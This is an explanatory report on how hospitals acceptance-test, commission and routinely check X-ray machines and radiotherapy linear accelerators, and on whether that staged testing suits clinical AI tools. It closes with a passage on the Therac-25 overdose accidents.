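# Acceptance testing and commissioning of medical equipment as a model for testing hospital AI, before use and after it changes

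## How medical equipment and clinical AI are tested before use

Hospitals test radiological equipment before using it on patients and keep testing it until it leaves service. Medical physicists, hospital scientists who are independent of the companies that sell the equipment, do most of this work. They help write the specification, which is agreed at purchase and states what the machine must do and how well. After installation, acceptance tests show whether the machine meets the specification. The physicist then commissions the machine by measuring and configuring it for the hospital's own patients, rooms and procedures. From then on, staff repeat some of the measurements on a schedule as quality control (QC). In this report, "staged testing" means all of these steps.

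Hospitals now also use artificial intelligence (AI) programs that outline organs on a scan, flag mammograms that may show cancer, or estimate which inpatients are becoming dangerously ill. Medical physicists have proposed testing these programs in the same stages. In *Artificial intelligence in medicine* (2024), a commentary introducing a task group of the American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM), Mahmood, Shukla-Dave and colleagues argued that hospitals should install an AI tool the way they install an imaging device. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) turns the proposal into a full procedure in its guideline *Clinical Implementation of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Medical Imaging and Radiotherapy* (2026).

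### An X-ray machine from purchase to patient

*ACPSEM position paper* (Ireland, Perdomo and colleagues, 2024) recommends a programme for testing digital X-ray rooms in Australia and New Zealand, the ordinary kind used to image chests and broken wrists. It was written on behalf of the region's college of medical physicists and engineers, and it divides the tests as follows.

| Stage | When | Who | Purpose |
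|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance testing | At purchase | Medical physicist | Verify that the vendor supplied the equipment, including its software, as specified, and that it meets minimum safety standards |
| Commissioning | Before clinical use | Medical physicist | Verify that installation, configuration and calibration make it fit for clinical use; set baselines |
| Routine QC | Infrequently, e.g. yearly | Medical physicist | Verify that performance stays within acceptable criteria |
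| Performance checks | Frequently, e.g. monthly | Facility staff | Catch important changes early with a few quick tests |

The specification comes before any of this, and it limits what acceptance testing can achieve, because a hospital can hold a vendor only to written promises. *AAPM‐RSS Medical Physics Practice Guideline 9.b*, which covers high-precision radiotherapy, therefore calls for the physicist to help choose and specify the equipment and to supervise the acceptance tests, which check it against the purchase agreement.

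Acceptance tests on the X-ray machine are mostly simple physics, and the pass limits are the same at every hospital. The physicist makes at least five identical exposures and measures the output of each; the standard deviation divided by the mean must not exceed 0.05. The tube voltage must be within 5 per cent of the selected voltage.

An automatic exposure control ends an X-ray exposure once enough radiation has reached the detector. Acceptance testing checks that it does so consistently, while commissioning sets how much radiation is enough. Ireland and colleagues hold that no single target suits every X-ray system, because the right amount varies with the detector, the beam and the clinical use. They advise the physicist to start from the manufacturer's figure and settle the target with the department. A machine could therefore pass every acceptance test and still consistently deliver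 the wrong dose for its job. Commissioning also depends on the intended use and on all the hardware and software to which the equipment connects, according to an older IAEA report on image-guided radiotherapy quoted in lecture slides from the International Centre for Theoretical Physics (ICTP) in Trieste.

During commissioning the physicist also records the baseline, the performance against which staff will compare later checks. Each month a radiographer can then put a standard filter in the beam, make one exposure under automatic control and compare the readings with the baseline. The current-time product, roughly the amount of X-ray output the machine produced, should fall within 20 per cent of baseline, a limit called the tolerance. A larger deviation, the action level, obliges the hospital to correct the fault or stop using the equipment. For some measurements Ireland and colleagues give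 both levels, using "should" for the tolerance and "must" for the action level. For example, a standard measure of the detector's sharpness should stay within 0.2 cycles per millimetre of its baseline and must stay within 0.4.

In American mammography, the action level is legally binding. The Code of Federal Regulations, in its online edition (the eCFR), sorts failed tests by urgency. If a film-based unit gives too high a dose or produces a poor image of a phantom (a manufactured object with known properties that stands in for the patient), the facility must correct the cause before it examines anyone else with the failed component. For some other failures, the facility has 30 days to correct the cause.

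After a repair or replacement, equipment goes back to an earlier stage of testing. Ireland and colleagues require acceptance and commissioning tests on a replacement X-ray tube or detector, and they recheck the software's distance measurements after every reload or upgrade. Repeating all or part of commissioning after a change is called recommissioning. American mammography rules require a physicist's evaluation whenever a facility installs a unit, takes one apart and reassembles it, or changes or repairs a major component. The evaluation is required even if the unit has just passed a full survey, according to *MQSA Requirements for the Mammography Equipment Evaluations (MEE)*, a notice from Iowa's health department.

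A fault that begins the day after a scheduled test can last until the next one, and equipment can decline slowly while still passing each test. This weakness matters more for AI than for X-ray tubes. *Medical physics 3.0 versus 1.0*, a 2018 case study in digital radiography, describes QC tests as snapshots in time and adds that, with rare exceptions, nothing firmly requires a facility to compare them with its earlier results.

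### Who does the testing

The hospital is responsible for the tests, even where the vendor's engineers carry out some of them. The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for acceptance and constancy tests on X-ray equipment (IEC, 2024) assigns these tests to the organisation responsible for the equipment. In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists' *Imaging equipment from procurement to installation and commissioning* (2023) assigns acceptance testing to the hospital's physics expert, who compares the results with the vendor's specification.

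An independent physicist does not have to repeat every test. Ireland and colleagues expect the manufacturer's staff to run many acceptance tests during installation. They let the physicist rely on the results if these characterise the machine properly and the physicist reviews them and keeps a record. *AAPM Medical Physics Practice Guideline 8.b*, on radiotherapy accelerators, is stricter about test tools built into the machine, which the physicist must first check against an independent system. The guideline acknowledges that vendors understand their own designs best, but their tests often leave out safety checks in the clinical setting, such as whether the treatment-room door interlock works.

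Equipment sometimes fails part of its acceptance test. *Acceptance testing of a 0.35 T MR‐Linac*, by Al Khalifa, Ma and colleagues, describes a radiotherapy machine with a built-in magnetic resonance scanner that met its criteria except for very small radiation fields and for the couch's absorption of the beam at certain angles. An independent tester gives the hospital a record of such limits before the first patient is treated.

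With AI, the hospital relies more on the vendor. Mahmood and colleagues want manufacturers to supply a reference set (a fixed collection of cases with known answers), the performance to expect on it, tolerances for installation and upgrades, and ideally software that tracks performance over time. These are useful, but they all come from the vendor whose product is being tested. To judge the product independently, the hospital needs a second reference set drawn from its own patients.

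### A regulator's clearance and a hospital's test

A regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the manufacturer's evidence and clears a product for a stated use, and its decision covers every copy sold for that use, whereas a hospital tests one installation. European law has long treated the two separately. The 1997 patient-protection directive of Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, covered only the use of radiological installations and left the design, manufacture and marketing of devices to a separate directive. *Chapter VII Medical Exposures* of the 2013 Euratom directive, which replaced it, requires acceptance testing before the first clinical use, regular performance testing afterwards, and another test after any maintenance liable to affect performance. Iowa HHS makes the same distinction by defining "new" equipment as equipment new to the facility,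 so a second-hand mammography unit also needs an evaluation.

Mahmood and colleagues warn that cleared AI tools may perform worse in a new hospital, either because they generalise poorly or because staff use them for something outside the clearance. They cite Voter and colleagues, who tested a commercial program that detects bleeding inside the skull. The program was less accurate on a local set of cases, and some of its errors remained unexplained. Yet the European duty to test applies to "medical radiological equipment", and in 2024 Mahmood and colleagues could not point to a standardised protocol for testing AI tools locally.

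### What a clinical AI model does

Developers build a clinical AI model by adjusting the many numbers in a mathematical function, called parameters, until its outputs match the known answers for a large collection of past cases. Nobody writes out the resulting rule, so a physicist cannot check it line by line, as one might check a dose formula. Evidence that the model works has to come from running it on cases.

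Many models produce a score for each patient, and the hospital or vendor chooses a threshold, also called the operating point, above which the model flags the case. Two measures describe the result. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the model flags; specificity is the share of people without it whom the model leaves alone. In screening a third figure matters, the recall rate, which is the share of people whom the clinic calls back for further tests. Suppose that 1,000 people attend a screening programme, that 10 of them have cancer, and that the clinic calls back everyone the model flags. With invented figures for one model at two thresholds:

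| Threshold | Flagged, of 10 with cancer | Flagged, of 990 without | Sensitivity | Specificity | Recall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 8 | 99 | 80% | 90% | 10.7% (107 people) |
| Lower | 9 | 198 | 90% | 80% | 20.7% (207 people) |

Lowering the threshold finds one more cancer and calls back 99 more healthy people. Whether that is a good bargain depends on how many follow-up appointments the clinic can offer and how much harm a missed cancer does, which is why the choice belongs to commissioning. (In machine learning "recall" on its own is another name for sensitivity, as the IAEA glossary notes. The recall rate is something else.)

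The table also shows why testing a model is harder than testing an X-ray tube. A physicist can make five more exposures in a few minutes. To measure sensitivity, the hospital needs people who have the disease, and 1,000 consecutive patients include only ten. If the model detects eight of those ten, the result is statistically compatible with a true sensitivity from about 44 to 97 per cent. Hospitals can instead use a reference set that contains many more diseased cases than ordinary practice would provide, and Mahmood and colleagues ask for enough cases in each subgroup of the local population. Experts need a good deal of time to label such a set.

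The correct answers also arrive late. American mammography facilities already face this delay, because federal rules require them to audit their doctors' readings as well as their machines. At least once every 12 months, each facility calculates its recall rate, the cancers found per 1,000 patients screened, and the share of positive mammograms followed by a cancer diagnosis within a year. It also compares the readings with pathology results. The recall rate is available almost at once, but the other figures take up to a year, and the facility reviews a missed cancer only if it learns of it. Mahmood and colleagues propose this audit as a template for auditing AI.

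### Locked models and silent running

The argument for borrowing from equipment testing depends mostly on the model being locked, meaning that its parameters stay the same until someone installs a new version. A locked model that scores images will normally give the same image the same score a year later. The hospital can therefore run its reference set at commissioning, store the results as a baseline and run the set again later, much as a radiographer images the same phantom every month. If the results differ, something in the software or its settings has changed.

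Mahmood and colleagues have the hospital test the installed tool first on the vendor's reference set, to confirm that it works, and then on local cases from the archive. They call both steps acceptance testing. The IAEA guideline keeps the physicists' older distinction, in which acceptance testing checks performance against the vendor's specification and commissioning checks it against the hospital's own needs. The IAEA's usage is clearer, because a tool can meet its specification exactly and still suit the hospital badly.

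Archived cases may be scarce or out of date, and they do not pass through the live connections between scanner, archive and model. A silent trial partly addresses these problems. The hospital runs the model on current patients but hides its output from the clinicians making decisions, and testers later compare that output with what happened to the patients. Mahmood and colleagues place this trial after installation and before clinical use. It does not affect patients' care, but testers have to wait for the outcomes to appear. Because clinicians do not see the output, testers can measure how often the model would have raised a false alarm, but not whether nurses on a busy ward would have stopped responding to the alarms within weeks.

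### Four ways an installed system changes

When a vendor replaces an AI model, the change resembles fitting a new X-ray tube, and the IAEA guideline treats it that way, with a new round of acceptance and commissioning. The comparison is weaker when the software runs on the vendor's servers. Unless the contract requires notice, the hospital may then receive a new model without the engineer and service report that come with a new tube.

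**The hospital retunes or retrains it.** Retuning changes settings such as the threshold but leaves the model's parameters the same. In the table above, one such adjustment nearly doubled the number of people called back. Retraining changes the parameters themselves, usually with the hospital's own data. After either change, the old baseline no longer describes the system in use.

**The inputs change.** Mahmood and colleagues list new scanners, new software, altered imaging protocols and failing components among the causes. Equipment quality control only partly protects against this. The monthly check on the X-ray machine allows the average pixel value of the raw test image to differ from baseline by up to 20 per cent, and later processing may hide the difference from a radiologist. A model may not tolerate the same difference, so someone has to test whether it does.

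**The patients or the users change.** A hospital may take over a neighbouring district, a disease may become more common, or staff may start using a tool on children when it was designed for adults. Clinicians may also come to accept the model's output without checking it (automation bias), or lose the skill to do the task alone.

Drift is a change in a model's performance caused by changes in its inputs or patients while the model itself stays the same. Re-running an old reference set will not reveal drift, because the model will still get the same scores on those cases. The hospital needs to test the model on recent cases, and it needs something to prompt that test, because a shift in the patient population does not generate a service report.

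Staged testing was developed for machines whose important changes mostly come with a visible event, such as a repair, and whose performance a physicist can measure again the same afternoon. Clinical AI often changes without such an event and cannot be remeasured as quickly. Whether staged testing can still protect patients depends on whether a hospital can find out about a change before it does harm, and whether it then has a baseline good enough to justify taking the system out of use and a person with the authority to do so.

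## A radiotherapy linear accelerator: from purchase to routine checks

A linear accelerator treats cancer with a beam of high-energy X-rays or electrons. The head of the machine turns around the patient so that beams from many angles cross in the tumour, and the surrounding tissue receives a lower dose. Metal blocks called jaws and two banks of thin movable leaves, the multileaf collimator, shape each beam. A gas-filled detector inside the head, the monitor chamber, measures the radiation passing through it and ends the exposure after a set number of monitor units. A separate program, the treatment planning system, calculates beforehand how many monitor units to give from each angle and the dose each part of the body will receive.

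A hospital has to test both the accelerator and the planning system, because an accelerator that works perfectly will still give the wrong dose if the planning system has miscalculated. The usual aim is a delivered dose within 5 per cent of the prescribed one. *Task Group 142 report* (Klein, Hanley and colleagues, 2009), the AAPM's main document on checking accelerators, traces its limits back to that figure. An older AAPM report divided the 5 per cent by assuming that separate errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. Errors of 2, 2, 2 and 3 per cent then come to √(4 + 4 + 4 + 9), or about 4.6 per cent. The formula holds only if the errors are independent, and these four would add up to 9 per cent if they were all in the same direction.

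### From the contract to the first patient

The American College of Radiology's *ACR–AAPM Technical Standard for External-Beam Radiation Therapy Treatment Planning* gives the physicist the same role in buying a planning system as in buying an accelerator, and the vendor must demonstrate at acceptance that the system performs as agreed. According to *AAPM Medical Physics Practice Guideline 8.b*, some accelerators meet their manufacturer's specification for jaw position but cannot meet the guideline's limit of 2 mm. The physicist and the vendor's engineer must then work out what the machine can realistically achieve, and the hospital must restrict its treatments accordingly. Unless the hospital wrote the tighter limit into the contract, the vendor has delivered what the contract required.

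After acceptance, the physicist measures the beam, usually by moving a small detector through a tank of water and recording how the dose falls with depth and varies across the beam. Water is used because it absorbs radiation much as soft tissue does. The planning system calculates doses with a mathematical model of the beam, and the physicist adjusts the model's parameters until its calculations reproduce the measured doses. One parameter, the dosimetric leaf gap, accounts for radiation that leaks through the rounded ends of the collimator leaves.

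The physicist then checks the model on phantoms whose size, shape and material differ from those used to collect the beam data. A model can fit the data used to build it and fail on other data, which is why developers of AI models also hold back some of their cases for testing. The physicist also confirms that scans and treatment instructions pass correctly between the scanner, the planning system and the electronic record.

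Physicists traditionally compared each year's measurements with the beam data from commissioning. Since 2023 the AAPM guideline has instead used the planning system's own model as the main reference for dose, because AAPM guidance lets some of the model's calculated values differ from measured ones by 2 per cent. If the model calculates a dose 2 per cent below the original measurement and the beam has since drifted 2 per cent above it, a comparison with the old measurement shows a difference of only 2 per cent, but the patient receives about 4 per cent more than the plan states. The daily and monthly instruments have their own baselines, which the physicist links to the main reference at least once a year.

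The hospital then runs an end-to-end test, in which a phantom goes through the department as a patient would. The usual staff scan it, outline the target, plan the treatment, position the phantom and irradiate it, and a detector inside records the dose. At commissioning, an outside body must analyse the result. The hospital repeats the test every year, with its own equipment if necessary. The measured dose must be within 5 per cent of the planned dose, and the physicist must investigate any difference of 3 per cent or more. Because an error in one step can hide an error in another, the guideline still requires the separate tests of each component.

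Before release, the physicist writes a commissioning report and gives the clinical team a summary of the system's known limitations. The physicist and the team agree on written procedures, and staff should show they are competent in these procedures before they plan treatments alone.

### The daily, monthly and annual checks

The AAPM has revised its recommendations several times since 2009. AAPM (2021) issued step-by-step instructions for the Task Group 142 tests, with estimates of the staff time they take, and the shorter practice guideline of 2017 gave way to version 8.b in 2023. These are some of the limits in version 8.b for a general-purpose machine:

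| Test | Daily or weekly | Monthly | Annual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output (dose per monitor unit), X-rays and electrons | 3% (daily) | 2% | 1% |
| Evenness of the beam across the field | 2% (daily) | 2% | 2% |
| X-ray energy, from the fall of dose with depth | – | 1% | 1% |
| Lasers or other positioning system | 2 mm (daily) | 1 mm | – |
| Collimator leaf position | 0.5 mm (weekly) | – | – |
| Spread of the beam centre as the machine rotates | – | – | 2 mm diameter |
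| Door interlock stops the beam | Works (daily) | – | – |
| End-to-end phantom test | – | – | 5% |

The limits for output tighten from daily to monthly to annual checks because the measurements become more accurate. Each morning a radiographer places a simple detector on the couch and compares its reading with a baseline. The physicist usually does the monthly tests, using better instruments. Once a year the physicist measures the output in water with a detector that an accredited laboratory has calibrated within the previous two years. Someone outside the hospital must confirm the result, for instance by supplying small dosimeters for the hospital to irradiate and send back.

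The three output limits have not changed since Task Group 142, but some other limits have been loosened and others tightened. Klein and colleagues allowed the beam's evenness to change by 1 per cent in the monthly test, half the limit in version 8.b. For the leaves, they recommended a weekly inspection by eye and a monthly measurement to 1 mm. Version 8.b specifies a weekly measurement to 0.5 mm, on the ground that inspection by eye misses errors that matter. Klein and colleagues also set stricter limits for more demanding treatments. In the morning check, they allowed positioning lasers to be 2 mm out on a conventional machine, but only 1 mm out on one that gives a few very large, tightly focused doses.

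The new guideline treats the figures in the table as action levels and encourages each physicist to set a narrower tolerance based on the machine's normal performance. Results between the tolerance and the action level fall in a warning range, where treatment continues while the physicist looks for the cause. Most modern accelerators stay well within the action levels, so a hospital that uses only those levels will notice a fault late.

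### A beam output that rises for six months

The output of new accelerators tends to rise. *Long‐term experience of MPC across multiple TrueBeam linacs* reports an increase of 3 to 4 per cent a year on eight machines during their first three years. *Visual Analysis of the Daily QA Results of Photon and Electron Beams* reports a rise of about 0.25 per cent a month over five years on another model and attributes it to the sealed monitor chamber, which slowly leaks gas. With less gas, the chamber registers less of the radiation that passes through it, so the beam stays on longer before the chamber reaches the set count.

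Suppose a physicist calibrates a beam exactly on day 0, sets the daily detector's baseline the same day and measures the output again every 30 days. The output rises steadily for 180 days and then levels off. The table shows when each check would first find the output over the limit if it rose at the typical rate of 0.25 per cent a month, or at a faster rate of 0.6 per cent a month. The 1 per cent tolerance is an example of what a hospital might choose.

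| Check | Limit | Slow rise (1.5% in all) | Fast rise (3.6% in all) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily, local tolerance | 1% | Day 121 | Day 51 |
| Monthly, action level | 2% | Never | Day 120, at 2.4% |
| Daily, action level | 3% | Never | Day 151 |
| Annual calibration | 1% | Day 365, at 1.5% | Day 365, at 3.6% if nobody has acted |

With the fast rise, the morning reading passes the tolerance on day 51. Treatment continues while the physicist looks for a cause and decides how long the machine may run in the warning range. If nobody has set a tolerance, the first failure comes at the monthly check on day 120. The physicist should then repeat the measurement with a second instrument, in case the detector is at fault. The physicist should also check the beam's energy, because a change in energy alters the output too. If the rise is real, the physicist corrects the calibration and confirms the daily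 detector's baseline.

Klein and colleagues let treatment continue after a small excess like this one if the hospital schedules the repair or adjustment within one or two working days. A gross dose error or a broken safety interlock stops treatment at once. If a hospital relied only on the daily action level, the radiographers would report the fault to the physicist on day 151, and the physicist would decide whether to close the machine or restrict its use. By then, a patient finishing a six-week course would have received, on average, about 2.6 per cent too much radiation.

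The slow rise is harder to detect because it never exceeds a daily or monthly action level. Patients receive up to 1.5 per cent too much radiation until the annual calibration. That is a small overdose, but it uses nearly a third of the 5 per cent allowance. A tolerance of 1 per cent would have revealed it eight months earlier.

Real readings scatter around the trend, so the dates would be less exact. Hossain (2014), in *Output trends, characteristics, and measurements of three megavoltage radiotherapy linear accelerators*, found noisy output with slow, irregular cycles in nine beams. The outputs of different-energy beams from the same machine sometimes changed almost together and sometimes were only loosely related, which is a good reason to check every beam. Daily checks do still catch slow rises. *An automated daily QA strategy for dosimetry and imaging guidance check* describes a machine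 whose daily readings rose slowly between February and August 2024, until staff adjusted its output.

### After a repair or an upgrade

Physicists don't repeat all of commissioning after every repair. Under the AAPM guideline, each physicist should list common repairs and the tests that must follow each one, starting from the vendor's recommendations. A new monitor chamber may require measurements of the beam's evenness and output, while a smaller repair may need only a spot check of the output. Work on the lamp or mirror that projects the outline of the field onto the patient requires a test that the light and radiation still coincide. Such repairs are needed regularly. *The lifetime of a linac monitor unit ion chamber* reports that chambers in one clinic lasted about 4.75 years on average before their first replacement.

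Software is harder to judge, because an upgrade can change a setting with no apparent connection to its purpose. In one American incident-reporting system, updates and upgrades made up 30 per cent of the reported incidents involving equipment testing. The guideline also cites Jairam and colleagues' analysis of recalls, which found that recalls of accelerator control software involved wrong doses or wrongly aimed beams four times as often as recalls for defects in the accelerators themselves. The physicist must therefore read the vendor's bulletins as soon as they arrive and should review any critical setting that an upgrade may have changed.

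The American College of Radiology suggests that the physicist save a set of reference plans when commissioning the planning system, and later recalculate them to see whether the doses have changed. A checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, can also reveal that someone has accidentally altered the beam model.

Physicists can decide how much to retest by using the risk analysis that the AAPM's Task Group 100 endorsed in 2016. The group set out to update an older list of equipment tests, but its members concluded that the clinical process, with its many decisions and hand-overs, might now carry more risk than the equipment (Halvorsen, 2019, *Focus on clinical workflows*). In their method, staff list the ways each step could fail and score each failure for how often it is likely to occur, how severe the result would be and how hard it would be to detect. They multiply the three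 scores and address the failures with the highest totals first.

An upgrade to the software that moves the collimator leaves can illustrate the scoring, using invented scores out of 10 for likelihood, severity and difficulty of detection. A wrong leaf offset might be fairly unlikely (3) but serious (8) and hard to notice (8), and multiplying these gives 192. A failed "beam on" lamp might score 3, 2 and 1, which gives 6. The physicist would therefore measure the leaves and deliver a complex test plan before checking the lamp.

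The scores also depend on how a hospital uses its machine. The AAPM guideline compares two clinics. One treats only prostates and shifts its couch in three directions, so a ruler may be enough to check the couch. The other treats small brain tumours and also tilts and rotates the couch, so it needs a phantom that tests all six movements more precisely.

Risk scores can look more exact than they are. Faught and colleagues, whose survey the guideline describes, asked 2,000 physicists to score 11 ways treatment delivery might fail. The 184 who replied disagreed about the risks. Smith, Balter and colleagues (2017), in *AAPM Medical Physics Practice Guideline 8.a*, used risk scores to choose which tests to recommend, but kept the low-scoring check of the "beam on" lamp because many American states require it. The 2023 committee did not repeat the scoring, reasoning that risks differ from clinic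 to clinic. It asks each hospital to analyse its own risks and treats its published list as the minimum. A hospital that has done so should still think hard before dropping any listed test.

### What outside audits find

The best evidence on how well commissioning works comes from the Houston centre of the Imaging and Radiation Oncology Core (IROC), which checks hospitals' radiotherapy, including for clinical trials. It supplies phantoms that imitate parts of the body and contain film and small dosimeters. The hospital plans and irradiates the phantom as if it were a patient, and IROC compares the measured dose with the dose the hospital's planning system predicted. The two must agree within 7 per cent for the head-and-neck phantom, which is looser than the usual clinical aim of 5 per cent.

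According to *Quality Assurance for Clinical Trials*, the pass rate for that phantom rose from about 69 per cent in 2001 to 91 per cent a decade later. Over the same period, only 69 per cent of all irradiations would have passed a 5 per cent limit.

Kerns, Stingo and colleagues (2017), in *Treatment Planning System Calculation Errors Are Present in Most Imaging and Radiation*, looked for the cause of the failures. They built an independent dose calculator from IROC's reference measurements of common accelerator types and used it to recalculate 259 head-and-neck irradiations. They counted a considerable error in a hospital's planning system when their calculator came closer to the measured dose than that system did, by at least 2 per cent on average or 3 per cent at a single point. They found such errors in 17 per cent of all irradiations and in 68 per cent of those that failed. On average,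 the reference calculator was also more accurate than the hospitals' own systems. Many of these hospitals would have done better with standard data than with the model they had commissioned.

Glenn, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Photon beam modeling variations predict errors in IMRT dosimetry audits*, traced the errors to particular parameters. Of 337 phantom irradiations between 2017 and 2019, 31 failed. The researchers compared each hospital's beam-model parameters with those of other hospitals that used the same kind of machine, and counted a value as atypical if it fell in the top or bottom tenth. Atypical values appeared in 68 per cent of the failures and 42 per cent of the good results. One hospital with an unusually large leaf gap had overestimated the dose by about 7 per cent. Hospitals that set this parameter high also tended to set the leaves' transmission high, and the two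 errors push the dose in the same direction, although the square-root formula assumes that errors are not linked in this way.

All 337 plans had passed the hospital's own check before treatment. At the hospital that was 7 per cent out, the check had compared planned and measured doses point by point, allowing a difference of 3 per cent or a shift of 3 mm. At least 96 per cent of the points in every field had passed.

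Glenn and colleagues also found hospitals whose atypical values gave very accurate doses, presumably because their machines were unusual, so these results do not mean that every hospital should use the same parameters. The planning system is also not always the cause of a failure. In *Dose calculation errors as a component of failing IROC lung and spine*, an independent recalculation was more accurate than the hospital's own in 93 per cent of the failed spine phantoms but in only 42 per cent of the failed lung phantoms.

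Newer audits cover harder treatments. In 2025, *Comprehensive end‐to‐end dosimetry audit for stereotactic body radiotherapy* reported on 782 plans at 128 centres in Australia and New Zealand, for treatments that give large doses in a few sessions. The pass rate was 96 per cent for soft tissue and 90 per cent for both spine and lung. The most common reason for failure was a wrong dose inside the target, followed by errors in lining up the phantom with its images. Pass rates are lower for proton therapy, which uses a different kind of machine. *Trends and Challenges* reports 402 proton phantom irradiations from 2009 to 2024, including repeat attempts, of which about 24 per cent failed. Almost all the brain phantoms passed, but only 57 per cent of the liver phantoms did.

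An audit can miss errors too. In *A comparison of IROC and ACDS on‐site audits*, investigators deliberately put errors into a planning system and had the American and Australian auditors test it. Both teams found the errors in the data on depth and wedge-shaped beams but missed a 2 per cent error in very small fields.

These findings have revived a dispute over how much a hospital should measure itself. Accelerators now leave the factory so nearly identical that vendors offer ready-made beam models. In *Abstract Book PART II* (2026), from the congress of the European radiotherapy society ESTRO, the physicist Eduard Gershkevitsh argues that these models could make commissioning faster and more accurate, and that hospitals should put more effort into validating the whole system. Work by Kerns and colleagues supports the claim about accuracy. If hospitals adopt vendors' models, outside audits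 will matter more, because the same company will supply the machine, the beam model and often the test tools.

### Where the law requires the tests

In the European Union, the 2013 Euratom directive requires testing of accelerators as well as scanners. It sets no limit for beam output, so hospitals take their limits from national rules and professional guidelines.

The United States has no federal programme for accelerators like the one for mammography, and the states are the main regulators of their use. Many states require a "beam on" indicator and maintenance records. Klein and colleagues say that they did not write their recommendations as regulations, and the American College of Radiology warns against using its standard in court to judge a practitioner's decisions. An American physicist may therefore depart from the published limits for a good reason, unless state rules forbid it.

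### Snapshots and trends

Medical physicists themselves have complained that periodic tests are only snapshots. *Medical physics 3.0 versus 1.0* supports this with the example of an X-ray unit at a Texas cancer hospital. The unit had passed all its tests, but in June 2015 a radiologist complained about prominent lines across a chest image. Engineers recalibrated the detector, and its contrast-to-noise ratio, a measure of how well faint differences stand out, rose from 6.85 to 12.91. The manufacturer's lower limit was 3, so both values passed.

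The physicists looked back through the hospital's weekly results, stored since 2001, and saw that the ratio had dropped at about the time engineers replaced the detector. A second measure, recorded at the annual tests, showed that the calibration had been wrong since before the previous four tests. Based on the service records, the probable cause was that someone loaded the wrong backup file after the computer holding the detector's original calibration failed.

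This criticism of how hospitals read their results is fair, but the weekly snapshots also provided the evidence that solved the case. In its accelerator guideline, the AAPM now tells physicists to look for patterns in their results and to act if a trend is approaching a limit. Klein and colleagues had already asked staff to report any sudden departure from the usual reading, even within the limits. Physicists have also studied trends in accelerator output for years, including in the work on leaking monitor chambers.

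A trend in these measurements needs interpretation because it may come from the detector rather than the accelerator. *Seasonal variations in measurements of linear accelerator output* describes machines at a Toronto hospital whose measured output rose for several months and then fell. An earlier report from another centre had suggested that humidity might be affecting both the accelerator and the detector. A physicist who adjusted the accelerator because the detector had changed would introduce an error where there had been none. Hospitals increasingly use the imaging panels built into accelerators for routine checks, which creates a similar problem because the panels slowly lose sensitivity.

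### Why the method works for accelerators

Physicists can resolve doubts about dose because dose has a physical standard. Each hospital's reference detector has a calibration traceable to a standards laboratory, so "2 per cent too high" means the same in different hospitals and on different manufacturers' machines. Sepsis has no equivalent physical standard, and experts who label medical images often disagree.

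They also know a good deal about how accelerators fail. Chambers leak, leaf motors wear and lamps slip out of line, each at a roughly predictable pace. Klein and colleagues could therefore schedule monthly checks for things unlikely to change within a month, and daily checks for those that could harm a patient sooner. Testers who lack such knowledge largely have to guess how often to check.

Routine checks also depend on the device changing little between them. A morning output check protects patients treated that afternoon only because the output seldom changes much in a few hours. A locked AI model's performance is that steady only while the patients and scanners stay the same.

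Finally, the tester has to be independent of the machine, and the routine checks should be independent of each other. The AAPM guideline recommends using different instruments for the daily, monthly and annual checks, and different people where possible, because a single miscalibrated detector used for all three could hide the same error indefinitely. Even a clinic with only one detector can keep separate spreadsheets for its monthly and annual results, so that a corrupted formula in one does not affect the other.

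## Radiotherapy accidents in which testing failed or was not repeated

In three of the four accidents described here, the accelerator worked properly, but patients received the wrong dose because someone had used incorrect data or arithmetic in their treatment. Faulty software in an accelerator called the Therac-25 caused the fourth. On the day the machine gave a man in Texas a fatal overdose, a physicist checked its calibration and found nothing wrong. The routine output checks that hospitals run on every accelerator would not have prevented any of the four accidents.

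### The Therac-25, 1985 to 1987

Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses to six people in the United States and Canada. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the events from lawsuits and government files. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had installed 11 of the machines, which could treat patients with either electrons or X-rays. Producing X-rays required an electron beam about 100 times stronger than for electron treatment, and a turntable had to move a metal target and a filter into the beam's path. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient received an enormous dose.

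On the earlier Therac-20, separate circuits and mechanical interlocks prevented this. AECL did not duplicate all of them on the Therac-25 and relied more on software, which one programmer had developed from routines for older models. AECL left programming errors out of its 1983 safety analysis, reasoning that extensive testing had already reduced them. The Therac-20 contained one of the same errors, but there it only blew fuses and tripped breakers. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, had noticed that this happened whenever a new class of students practised on the machine, and he traced the cause after hearing about the Therac-25 accidents. Much of the older machine's safety record was therefore due to its circuits, and the record was weak evidence that the software was safe.

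In July 1985 a patient in Hamilton, Ontario, received an estimated 130 to 170 gray (Gy, the unit of absorbed radiation dose). A normal treatment is about 2 Gy. AECL could not reproduce the fault, but suspected a switch that indicated the turntable's position. It modified the switch system and the software, then told hospitals that safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000. The clinic's consultant recommended a separate device to measure the turntable's position, and the Canadian regulator asked for one in November, but AECL did not fit it.

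That December a woman in Yakima, Washington, developed striped reddening on her hip after treatment on a machine with the new switches. The hospital's physicist later wrote that AECL's claim to have improved the machine had kept the staff from believing she had received an overdose. The repair had probably addressed the wrong fault.

The cause became clearer at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas. In March 1986 an operator typed "x" for X-rays, noticed the mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electrons. The software took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets and could miss a correction made in that time. The turntable then moved to the electron position, but other settings stayed as they were for X-rays. According to Leveson and Turner, the patient received an estimated 165 to 250 Gy in less than a second instead of 1.8 Gy, and the display showed an underdose. AECL's engineers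 tested the machine for a day without reproducing the fault. The centre put it back into use on 7 April, and four days later the machine overdosed a second patient in the same way.

The hospital physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed, until they could produce the fault at will. AECL's engineer also failed to reproduce it until Hager explained that the typing had to be fast.

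AECL first told hospitals to remove the cap of the cursor key and tape over its contacts. The FDA rejected the letter as inadequate and asked for a full plan. They were still arguing over the plan in January 1987, when a different error gave a second patient in Yakima 80 to 100 Gy instead of 0.86. A counter in the software returned to zero on every 256th pass, and at zero the software skipped the check on the turntable's position. This man and both Tyler patients died of complications from their overdoses.

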